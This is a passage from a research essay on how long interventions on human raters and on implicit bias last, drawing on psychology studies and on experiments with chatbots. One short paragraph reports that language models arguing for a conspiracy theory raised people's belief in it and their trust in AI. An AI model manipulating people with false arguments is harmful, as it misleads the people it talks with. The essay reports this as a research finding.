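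"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" describes an experiment in which raters judged whether 1,351 tweets were offensive. Five people rated each tweet in each of three conditions, with different people in each condition. One group saw the tweet's likely dialect, another was encouraged to consider the author's likely race, and a third got neither kind of information. For tweets in African American English, the share of ratings saying that the tweet could offend someone was 42.5% with no information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. The share saying that the tweet offended the rater personally was 26.9% with no information, 18.0% with the race and 23.2% with the dialect, but the difference in average ratings between the dialect and no-information groups was not significant.

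Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap et al. note. Others may have learned something relevant, since a word that is an insult in one dialect can be a greeting in another. Raters saw the information with the tweets, so they did not have to remember it from one day to the next.

### Asking people to set their own interests or opinions aside

Other researchers have tried to reduce the influence of what raters think or stand to gain. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked crowd workers to detect bias in statements on disputed topics. Workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, even when they were experienced. The researchers found that interventions during the task, such as reminding workers that they might be biased, could reduce this bias.

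In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose fair rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. Those who did not know their position in the group were more likely to tell the AI to prioritize the worst-off.

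The researchers then told people their position and let them choose again, when some had a selfish reason to switch. People who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their choice than people who had known it all along. This comes close to a test of endorsement, because they now knew their position and could still change their choice. But they may also have wanted to look consistent, and they made the second choice in a later round of the same study, without weeks to reflect.

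### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

Treiman and colleagues brought participants back. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Both get nothing if the offer is rejected, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that payouts were $1 to $6. People who believed they were training an AI were more willing to give up money to get fair splits.

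The change persisted when participants returned and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. This is direct evidence against premise 2, at least for one task, because the change outlasted the reason for it. Such persistence is not necessarily good, since a developer who later wanted to know how these people ordinarily bargain would get a misleading answer.

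The reason for the behaviour is uncertain. The researchers did not ask people about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three, suggested that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking much about the future AI. Returning players may also have remembered and repeated their earlier choices.

### What the researchers tested

The table shows which of the four senses of stability each group of researchers examined. A dash means that they reported no test.

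| Intervention | Persistence | Repeatability | Transfer | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |
| Lesson (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | – | – | To a new game, for one rule of two | Agreement with the rule, asked in the same session |
| New question (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | – | – | Regret wording tried in two versions of the game, no significant effect in either | – |
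| Video of the AI (Dandekar and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |
| Author's dialect or race (Sap et al.) | – | – | – | – |
| Veil of ignorance (Weidinger and colleagues) | – | – | – | Second choice after people learned their position |
| Told that choices train an AI (Treiman and colleagues) | Effect remained in a later session | Similar average effect in new groups, not in the same people | – | – |

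Repeatability matters most to a developer who plans to use an intervention before every session, but none of these researchers gave the same people the same intervention twice to see whether their judgments matched. Persistence matters mainly for lessons, because a developer can include on-screen numbers, new questions and facts about an author with every item.

Endorsement may be the hardest of the four to test. In choice blindness experiments, researchers ask people to choose between two options, then secretly present the rejected option as their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that raters in a 2026 experiment of this kind did not detect swapped preferences. If raters will accept an answer they never gave, their approval of their real answers is weak evidence that they hold the views behind them. A study of endorsement would need to include some swapped answers to measure how often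 raters approve of answers they didn't give.

Testing persistence would be simpler and fairly cheap. If we assume, as above, that choices by the same person correlate at 0.1, about 80 people per group would reduce the margin of error for a lesson in partial return to 5 points, which is enough to tell whether most of a 22-point gain remains a week later. At the rates that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid, the two sessions would cost roughly $3,000, including payments to people whose data the researchers would have to discard.

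## How fast the effects of implicit-bias interventions fade

Psychologists who study implicit bias have tested premise 2, that the effect of a session-level intervention soon fades, far more thoroughly than anyone who studies raters. In their largest experiments, more than 6,000 students received one of nine short interventions or none and took a test of implicit bias. Most took the test again a few days later, and by then the effects had almost entirely gone. However, the test measured how quickly people pressed keys, whereas a rater gives a considered judgment.

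### The Implicit Association Test

Implicit measures are tests that infer attitudes from the speed or pattern of responses, and the most common is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the race version, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts them with two keys as quickly and accurately as they can. Black faces share a key with bad words and White faces with good words in one block, and the faces swap keys in another. Half the people do the blocks in the opposite order.

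The score, called D, compares a person's speed in the two blocks:

D = (average time when Black faces share a key with good words − average time when White faces do) / standard deviation of the person's response times

Suppose someone averages 850 milliseconds in the first case and 700 in the second, and their times have a standard deviation of 300. Their D is the 150-millisecond gap divided by 300, or 0.5. Researchers divide by the standard deviation because people who respond slowly tend to have larger gaps. Psychologists call a positive score an implicit preference for White people over Black people.

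D is a score for one person, so researchers usually describe the effect of an intervention with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If a control group averages 0.48, a treated group averages 0.27 and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.43, then d is 0.21/0.43, or about 0.49.

### The 2014 contest

In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) held a contest to find the best short intervention. Research teams submitted 17 interventions. An intervention qualified for the prize only if at least 85% of participants finished it within five minutes, and the winner would be the one that brought the average D closest to zero. Across four rounds, 17,021 non-Black people took part online, and the teams could revise their interventions between rounds.

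Eight of the 17 interventions worked. Most of these linked Black people with something good and White people with something bad, or gave people a way to override their first reaction. Appeals to equality mostly failed, and so did perspective-taking, which others have proposed for raters. Small changes in design made a large difference. One team had people imagine surviving a catastrophe with a group of mostly Black friends, which had an effect of 0.12. When the team added White enemies, the effect rose to 0.73, but it fell to 0.21 in the next round.

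The successful interventions transferred only weakly to implicit preferences involving Asian and Hispanic people. None consistently changed people's stated racial preferences. All participants took the IAT right after the intervention, so the contest could not measure how long the effects lasted.

### Retesting after a delay

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) retested the eight successful interventions, and a sham that taught people to cheat on the IAT, in a sequel also called *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*. Study 1 had 1,021 students from two universities, of whom about 85% returned, after 3.28 days on average. Study 2 had 5,295 students from 17 universities, of whom about 92% returned, after 1.90 days on average. The return rate did not depend on which intervention people had received.

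The table combines the two studies. Effects are reductions in the IAT score compared with the control group, in units of Cohen's d.

| Intervention | What people did | Instruction for the first test | Immediate effect | Delayed effect (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking (sham) | Learned how to cheat on the IAT | Slow down for one pairing, speed up for the other | 1.03 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
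| Vivid story | Imagined a White man attacking them and a Black man rescuing them | Keep the story in mind | 0.52 | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
| If-then plan | Resolved to think "good" on seeing a Black face | Follow the plan | 0.44 | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| IAT practice | Practised pairing Black with good, using admired Black and notorious White people | None | 0.40 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Dodgeball game | Played with helpful Black teammates against White cheats | Think "Black = good" and remember the game | 0.39 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21) |
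| Survival scenario | Read about Black friends and White enemies after a nuclear war | Think about the friends and enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.09) |
| Multiculturalism | Read and summarised a case for multiculturalism | Think "Black = good" | 0.29 | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| Go/no-go task | Pressed a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | None | 0.26 | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Word pairing | Saw Black faces with positive words and White faces with negative ones | None | 0.15 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) |

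The researchers were running many tests, so they set a stricter significance threshold than usual, p < 0.01, and no delayed effect met it. The if-then plan came closest, with p = 0.026 in Study 2, but the researchers considered this a likely false positive because they had tested nine interventions.

Excluding the sham intervention, the average effect fell from 0.35 to 0.06, about a sixth of its original size. All the interventions shared one control group, so an unusual result in that group would have affected every comparison. With this taken into account, the delayed average has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so anything from none to about two fifths of the original effect could have remained. The evidence of fading is stronger for some interventions than for others. Probably no more than about a third of the vivid story's effect survived. Word pairing had such a small effect at first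 that the delayed result does not rule out most of it remaining.

In Study 2, the control group's score also fell, from 0.58 on a test at the start of the first session to 0.48 on a second test in that session, and it was still 0.48 at the follow-up. This group received no intervention, and the researchers attribute such falls to experience with the test. The score of people who read the vivid story fell from 0.58 to 0.27, then rose to 0.43 at the follow-up. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 0.21 to 0.05, which means that only about a quarter of the improvement persisted. Without the control group for comparison, it would have looked like about half.

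### Why there is no decay curve

The students returned at different times. If the effects had still been fading when students began to come back, those who returned early should have shown larger effects than those who returned late. Lai and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it in either study. They concluded that the effects had faded within about a day, before most students returned.

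That conclusion is reasonable, but the data cannot show how quickly the effects faded during that day. If an effect of 0.35 halved every six hours, it would be about 0.02 after 24 hours, too small for even the larger study to detect. An effect that halved every ten minutes, or disappeared as soon as the first test ended, would look the same at the follow-up.

Measuring how fast the effects fade would require many people to return within the first few hours, and very few did. In Study 2, the researchers sent the invitation to the second session 24 hours after the first. In Study 1, an error gave students at one university both links at once, so 91 people took the second test within an hour and another 26 within a day. Those 91 were spread over ten groups, with only about nine in the control group. Even with all the treated groups combined, their difference from the control group has a margin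 of error of almost 0.3 on the D scale, about twice the average immediate effect. The students also chose when to return, so early and late returners may have differed in other ways.

Whether an effect lasts ten minutes or ten hours hardly matters to a developer who collects ratings every week, but it is important to one who gives raters a reminder at nine in the morning and collects ratings until five.

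### Fading, or the end of an instruction?

Six of the nine interventions, including the sham, told people what to think or do during the first IAT. Nobody repeated these instructions at the second session. Some of the apparent fading may therefore have occurred because people stopped following them.

People in the sham intervention, who had learned to cheat, changed their scores more than anyone else, but days later their scores were almost the same as the control group's. Presumably they had followed an instruction and then stopped, rather than changing their attitudes and then changing them back. The genuine interventions produced smaller changes, which also faded.

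The three interventions without an instruction also faded, from an average immediate effect of 0.27 to a delayed effect of about 0.05, so withdrawn instructions cannot explain all of the fading. IAT practice is the clearest case, since its effect fell from 0.40 to 0.04. But this effect may have had little to do with attitudes, because people had just rehearsed one of the two pairings that the test would time.

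Calanchini, Lai and Klauer (2021), in the third paper titled *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, reanalysed the data from the first two to find out what had changed in the first place. Their model uses the mistakes people make instead of their speed. Suppose Black faces share a key with good words, and a Black face appears. The person presses the wrong key with probability

P(error) = a·c·(1 − o) + a·(1 − c) + (1 − a)·(1 − c)·(1 − g)

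where a is the chance that an association between Black people and "bad" comes to mind, c is the chance that the person works out the correct key, o is the chance that they overcome the association when it conflicts with the correct key, and g is the chance that they press the "good" key when guessing. The first term covers people who know the right key but give in to the association. The second covers those who have the association and don't know the right key, and the third covers unlucky guesses.

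With a = 0.1, c = 0.95, o = 0.5 and g = 0.5, the error rate is 7.5%. Halving a to 0.05, which represents a weaker association, lowers the error rate to 5%. Raising o to about 0.76 has the same effect, but it represents a person who has become better at resisting an association that is as strong as before. Researchers can use the model to tell these changes apart by comparing errors across different kinds of face, word and pairing.

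Calanchini and colleagues found that interventions such as the vivid story and the dodgeball game mainly weakened the association between White people and "good" (d = 0.23), with no reliable overall effect on the association between Black people and "bad". The word-pairing and go/no-go tasks affected how people controlled their responses but did not reliably change either association. Calanchini and colleagues also suggest that an association could return to its old strength while some extra control remained, which might not show up in the D score.

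Whether a change has faded or an instruction has been withdrawn matters for raters, because a developer can repeat an instruction at every session. Lai and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically tested whether a reminder just before the second IAT would bring an effect back. Their results give some reason to expect that it would. The eight genuine interventions had the same average immediate effect in 2016 as in the 2014 contest, 0.35, and those that had worked best the first time tended to do so again (r = 0.91). The 2014 participants were online volunteers and the 2016 participants were students, so the results show that effects that vanish within days can be highly predictable across groups, but not that they recur in the same person.

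### How much of an IAT score is stable?

Individual IAT scores changed a great deal between tests. In the two studies, scores on any two of the three tests correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30, while people's stated racial preferences correlated at 0.84 and 0.86 between sessions. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that 58% of people fall on the same side of the average both times, compared with 50% by chance and 82% with a correlation of 0.85.

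Lai and colleagues suggest that their correlations were lower than in earlier work because they used a shortened test or because people responded differently to the interventions. But correlations between repeated IATs were already modest in earlier work. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical blog post, cites a correlation of about 0.4 between tests taken within a few hours of each other.

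Low correlations could come from temporary states or from random error. Temporary states would make tests from the same session agree better than tests from different sessions, but in Study 2 they did not. The two tests in the first session correlated at 0.25, and their correlations with the follow-up test were 0.25 and 0.27. This suggests that the low correlations come mostly from random error, although the intervention took place between the first two tests and may have lowered their correlation.

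The average scores returned to the level of the control group. Random error does not explain this, because it largely cancels out in the average of several hundred people. But it does limit conclusions about individuals. A person whose score fell by 0.3 after the vivid story and rose by 0.2 two days later may have had the same attitude throughout.

Psychologists disagree about what the stable part of the score represents. Keith Payne has argued that implicit bias is a state, because the parts of a single implicit test agree more closely than two tests taken on different occasions. But anything peculiar to one sitting of the test would create the same pattern. For example, in both 2016 studies, a computer randomly chose which pairing came first in each test, and scores on the first and last tests depended on that order. Replication Index's *Racial Bias as a Trait* (2019) quotes Brian Nosek,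 who helped run the 2014 contest and the 2016 studies, on whether the remaining variation is state or error. "Surely it is some of both, but we don't know how much", he said.

### People or places?

Vuletich and Payne (2019) offered another interpretation of Study 2 in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*. They reanalysed the data from 4,842 students by campus and found that campus averages returned to their earlier levels, but individual students' scores did not. Their explanation is that implicit bias depends more on a person's surroundings than on lasting attitudes. After the experiment, students still encounter the same people, images and inequalities on campus.

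If this is right, an intervention fades because the environment undoes it, and the score people return to was never a settled personal view. That would weaken premise 3 of the durability argument, that whatever stays the same is what a person values, because some of the stability might come from the campus.

The statistical evidence for this view is weaker than it first appears. Campus averages correlated at 0.72 between tests, far above the figure for individuals, but averages are less noisy than individual scores. With about 270 students per campus, a correlation of 0.72 would arise even if differences between campuses made up less than 1% of the variance in individual scores. Differences that small could be real, but they would explain little of why one student's score differed from another's. The changes in individual scores are equally hard to interpret, because a test as noisy as its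 correlations suggest would produce changes even if every student's attitude stayed fixed.

Gawronski (2019) argues that both the popular account of implicit bias and its critics have overlooked findings from wider research on attitudes. In the 2016 data, average scores returned to roughly the control group's level. The data cannot establish whether this happened because people have stable attitudes, because their surroundings stayed the same, or because the interventions had only changed how people took the test.

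### Does changing the score change anything else?

Most researchers tried to change implicit bias because they hoped this would make behaviour fairer. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test whether it did. Because the studies had compared different procedures, the paper used network meta-analysis, which can estimate how two procedures compare from studies that tested each against a third.

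The most effective types of procedure had effects of less than 0.30 on implicit measures. Giving people a goal of showing less bias had an effect of 0.29, and weakening an association directly had an effect of 0.23. These figures may be too high, because results that were not statistically significant appeared only about 37% as often as they should have, which suggests that many unsuccessful studies are missing.

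Effects on the attitudes people reported were smaller, and effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. Directly weakening an association had an effect of 0.10 on behaviour. Threatening procedures, such as making people give a speech before judges, had an effect of 0.39 on behaviour but almost none on implicit measures.

Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, meaning whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit bias. If they did, the change in bias should account for at least part of the change in behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with suitable data. The test was limited because noisy measures can hide a real connection and many studies recorded only a single act, such as how close someone sat to a Black person. The researchers consider the possibility that implicit associations are a "scar" left by repeated experience, with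 little influence of their own on what people do.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about persistence, because only 38 samples, fewer than 7%, included a delayed test. Lai and colleagues describe an earlier draft in which 22 of 585 studies looked beyond a single session. Nine found a lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results. This is a better record than that of the nine 2016 interventions, but some of the 22 studies used programmes that lasted much longer than five minutes.

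### From pressing keys to rating replies

Raters have time to read a reply, think about it and change their minds. The closest measure of such deliberate judgment in the 2016 studies came from asking people directly how warmly they felt toward Black and White people and which group they preferred. The interventions did not reliably change these answers even on the first day, so the studies cannot show how quickly a change in deliberate judgment fades.

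Study 2 provides little evidence that IAT practice had a lasting effect on stated preferences. People who had done the practice stated a slightly weaker preference for White people than the control group, by 0.15 both immediately and at the follow-up two days later, but neither difference met the researchers' threshold. The second difference adds little support to the first, because stated preferences were so consistent that a chance difference between the groups on the first day would have reappeared at the follow-up.

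Interventions within a single session can change deliberate judgments when they give people information relevant to the task, as the dialect labels in Sap et al. did. We can infer little from the IAT results about how long raters would remember what the labels taught them after the labels were removed, because learning a fact about dialect is different from keeping a story in mind during a test of speed.

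The consistency of stated preferences suggests that a retest of deliberate judgments could need fewer people than a retest of IAT scores. If researchers measure everyone before the intervention, adjusting for those first results removes about 74% of the follow-up variance in stated preferences, where the correlation is 0.86, but only 6% in IAT scores, where it is 0.25. A study of stated preferences would then need just over a quarter as many people to detect an effect with the same d. Ratings of individual chatbot replies may be less consistent than answers about race, which people have usually thought about before and can easily remember giving.

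Raters also judge many things they have no earlier opinion about. Forscher and colleagues left out studies of newly formed attitudes, but they describe one in which people read about unfamiliar policy proposals that researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. The attribution still influenced people's stated attitudes five days later. An intervention might therefore last longer when a rater is forming a first opinion about a new kind of reply than when it competes with an association the rater has held for years.

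## Interventions whose effects last for weeks or months

Some conversations of about ten minutes have changed people's beliefs and attitudes for two or three months, and a single training session has improved people's reasoning for about as long. These effects lasted longer than those of the nine interventions that psychologists tested against implicit bias, which makes premise 2 of the durability argument less secure. The longer-lasting interventions mostly gave people something to remember, such as facts or a method.

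### Conversations that changed beliefs

The clearest evidence of lasting effects comes from people who argued with a chatbot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

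In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, average belief changed by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so at most a small part of the original drop was reversed. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points immediately after the conversation.

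These exact figures need some caution. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reproduces a warning that *Science* published about the paper in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. These data still show a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

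Later experiments suggest that the evidence itself changes people's minds. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. *Dialogues on Democracy* tested Republicans who believed claims of election fraud and found that arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information.

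Conversations can change recent beliefs as well as long-held ones. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging.

False arguments can also persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Across 3,996 people, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Without the correction, the increase might have lasted as long as the reductions did.

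### A conversation at the door

Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether a conversation of about ten minutes could change attitudes toward transgender people. Canvassers in Miami knocked on voters' doors, asked for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider how this might resemble a transgender person's experience. A control group talked about recycling instead.

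The 501 people who came to the door received surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. To hide the connection with the visit, the researchers presented the surveys as part of a general opinion study and included dozens of unrelated questions. The treated group felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a thermometer scale and remained more accepting in all four surveys.

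The study also included an intervention whose effect faded. In the six-week survey, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement attacking laws of this kind, which immediately reduced support for the law in both groups. This effect had gone by three months, but the effect of the original brief treatment apparently persisted in the same people, on the same question. The treated group was still 0.30 points more supportive than the control group on a seven-point scale, although this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test.

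The wording of the question also mattered. The conversation had no detectable effect on support for the law after three days or three weeks. An effect appeared at six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question.

Replications in this area deserve a close look because an earlier paper on canvassing by the same organisation, by LaCour and Green, had appeared in *Science* the previous year and then been retracted. Broockman and Kalla's own larger experiments support the finding that effects persist, but the effects were much smaller. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) tested conversations about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people with 6,869 voters in seven places. One experiment found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations that lasted at least four months, and the other two found effects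 of about 0.08 and 0.04. If warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 is only 2 points.

### Training that changed how people reason

Training against cognitive biases resembles a lesson for raters more than a debate about a conspiracy does. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of single-session training, an instructional video and a computer game that gave people practice and feedback on their own biased answers. The games immediately reduced bias by at least 32%, and the videos by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were at least 24% for the games and at least 19% for the videos. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered.

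Sellier (2019) tested whether one of the games, which targeted confirmation bias, had effects outside the laboratory. According to the abstract quoted in Bownds (2019), *Training to reduce cognitive biases*, 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Depending on the course schedule, students trained either before or after the case, and nobody told them that it tested the training. Those who trained before it were 29% less likely than the others to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

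This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment, and the schedule was not a true random assignment. A 2021 review by Johan Korteling and colleagues found only 12 adequate studies of whether such training lasts or transfers. Training often still helped after two weeks or more, but only one study tested transfer to a different setting.

Training against prejudice has a more mixed record. In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) gave 53 students a 45-minute slideshow about implicit bias and five strategies for reducing it, such as noticing a stereotyped reaction and replacing it. Another 38 students only received their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The trained group's average IAT score fell from 0.47 to 0.32 after four weeks and 0.30 after eight, while the control group's went from 0.42 to 0.54 and then 0.47. The gap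 between the groups, adjusted for their initial scores, was 0.19, or about half a standard deviation, and part of it came from the rise in the control group's scores.

At two and six weeks, the researchers asked trained students how they had used each strategy. This would have reminded them of the training, so the study did not strictly test whether the effect lasts without repetition.

Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 students and tested them every other day for two weeks. This time, IAT scores fell equally in both groups, by about 0.15 in total. The earlier result may have been a false positive, or taking the test so often may have lowered everybody's score and hidden a real effect. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a later review, notes that nobody has reproduced the eight-week reduction.

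The training had a lasting effect on how serious a problem students considered racial discrimination to be. Over the two weeks, the trained group gained about 0.4 points on the control group on a ten-point scale, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, although the confidence interval only just excluded zero. Students also became more aware of their own bias, but this effect had faded by the second week. Their reported use of the strategies fell by about 12% a day, though some may just have grown tired of describing it. The researchers could not reproduce a third effect of the training.

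### Training people who grade performance

Rating AI is much like appraising employees or marking essays and speaking tests. The managers and examiners who do this work also apply general criteria to one case after another, and their employers often train them first. Much of the early training was about avoiding leniency (scoring everyone too high) and halo (letting one good quality raise all the other scores).

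Gary Latham and colleagues reported in 1975 that managers who had practised rating videotaped candidates in a workshop, with feedback, still made fewer errors than untrained managers six months later. In a 1978 study by John Bernardin, however, trained students made fewer errors when they first rated their instructors, but much of the benefit had gone by the next ratings a term later. John Ivancevich reported in 1979 that the benefits of a workshop for managers had weakened after a year.

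In 1995, Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara reached a similar conclusion about examiners for the speaking part of an English test for health professionals. They compared two training sessions about 18 months apart and a real round of testing soon after the second. Some examiners became harsher or milder between occasions, and Lumley and McNamara concluded that the effects of training may not last long. Their remedy was to retrain examiners before each round of testing, which relies on the effect being repeatable rather than persistent.

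A lasting effect is not always an improvement. In 1980 Bernardin and Pence found that training against leniency and halo could make ratings less accurate. The trained raters had learned to give lower and more varied scores, which is a mistake when an employee is good at everything.

Frame-of-reference training is meant to avoid this by teaching a shared standard. People score examples, compare their scores with experts' scores and learn why they differ. A 1994 meta-analysis by David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, and a 2012 update by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found an improvement of 0.50. Most of the experiments measured accuracy soon after the training, so they are weaker evidence of how long the improvement lasts than of how well the training works.

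Together, these studies suggest that good training for raters could last for much of a six-week contract, but that a developer should not count on it lasting a year. The studies are an imperfect guide, because a manager may appraise employees only once or twice a year and forget the lesson in between, while a rater who applies it to dozens of replies every day gets constant practice. Without feedback, though, that practice could also entrench mistakes.

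### People who drop out and studies that fail

Some people drop out of long-term studies, and those who remain may not be typical. In the doorstep experiment, 385 of the 501 people answered the three-month survey. If the conversation made those people 10 points warmer and had no lasting effect on the rest, the average effect across all 501 was 7.7 points. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made a similar check in their original analysis by assuming that the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had gone back to their initial beliefs, and the effect was still 12.7 points.

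Dropout is a much bigger problem in the two-year follow-up to the 2017 prejudice study. Students read an essay defending racial stereotypes, supposedly written for a campus newspaper, and posted a comment on it. 79% of trained students publicly disagreed with it, compared with 48% of the control group. But only 77 of the original 292 students finished the survey, and 31% of trained students agreed to take part, compared with 42% of the others. If the training had changed nobody's views but had annoyed some students into ignoring the invitation, the trained students who came back would look more opposed to stereotyping than the control group. The two groups of volunteers had been similar before the training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers found no significant difference in private agreement with the essay or in donations to a charity that fights discrimination.

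Missing studies, like missing participants, can bias the evidence. Researchers and journals have more reason to publish a surprising lasting effect than another one that faded, so the first report of a lasting effect will often exaggerate it. The sharp drop in effect size after the first doorstep experiment fits this pattern, as does the failure to reproduce the IAT result. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, a systematic review of work in realistic settings, found that many interventions were ineffective and identified none reliable enough for practical use. This criticism applies less to the chatbot experiments because other researchers have replicated the basic result.

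### What the lasting interventions have in common

Even after these allowances, premise 2 is false as a general claim about short interventions. It might still be true of those critics most have in mind, such as priming and mood changes. The table compares the interventions whose effects lasted with the vivid story, one of the nine whose effects faded.

| Intervention | New facts or arguments | Practice with feedback | Active reasoning | Repeated later | Latest test that found an effect |
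|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 months |
| Doorstep conversation | Some | No | Yes | No | 3 months, or 4 in a later experiment |
| Debiasing game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 months |
| Debiasing video | Yes | No | Not required | No | 2 months |
| Habit-breaking training | Yes | Feedback on one test | Yes | Questions about the strategies | 6 weeks, for concern about discrimination |
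| Workshop for managers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 months |
| Vivid story | No | No | Little | No | Same session |

All the lasting interventions taught people something. That makes sense, since people can recall a fact or a method long after the lesson, whereas a prime only makes them think of something they already know. Once they think of other things, or a mood passes, they have learned nothing that could influence their next judgment.

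But this pattern was identified after the fact, and it has exceptions. The attack advertisements made claims about transgender people, and their effect faded. One of the nine interventions whose effects faded had people read and summarise a case for multiculturalism, which involves both arguments and active reasoning. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* points to a different feature of the few bias programmes with longer-term effects: their designers aimed them at a specific audience and a specific process.

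The choice of measure could also explain much of the contrast. The researchers who found rapid fading used a noisy test of speed, while most of those who found lasting effects asked people what they thought or gave them problems to solve. In the 2017 prejudice study, the training had a lasting effect on stated concern but no distinguishable effect on the speed test. People can also remember an earlier answer to a direct question and repeat it to look consistent, which is much harder with reaction times.

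A few experiments varied one ingredient at a time. The comparison of games and videos suggests that practice with feedback makes the effect of training larger, but that the effect can last without it. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla suspected that active reasoning made their effect last, but warned that they had not tested this. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) tested the parts of such conversations separately, and the evidence favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. That result fits the idea that new information matters, and gives less support to exercises that only ask people to imagine another point of view.

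None of these experiments compared a lesson with a prime or a change of mood on the same judgments after the same delay. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning raters to five groups that get a cheerful film, a one-line reminder about padding, a written explanation of padding, the same explanation with practice and feedback, or nothing. All five would rate the same new replies that day and again a month later, with no further reminder. If only the two groups that read the explanation still differed from the untreated group after a month, that would be good evidence that information makes the effect last. The difference between those two groups would show what practice and feedback add.

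## Whether people repeat their moral judgments

People sometimes give different answers to the same moral question on different days, even if nobody has tried to influence them. In the studies below, their answers changed about one time in five on contested cases and very rarely on easy ones. Researchers need this baseline to judge whether an intervention's effect has faded, because some of the raters' answers would have changed anyway.

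### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts about each patient to make these pairs harder to recognise.

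In one contested pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. People chose Patient A 53% of the time.

The researchers measured response stability, the share of repeated presentations on which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A 16 times out of 20 has a response stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over 20 presentations, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

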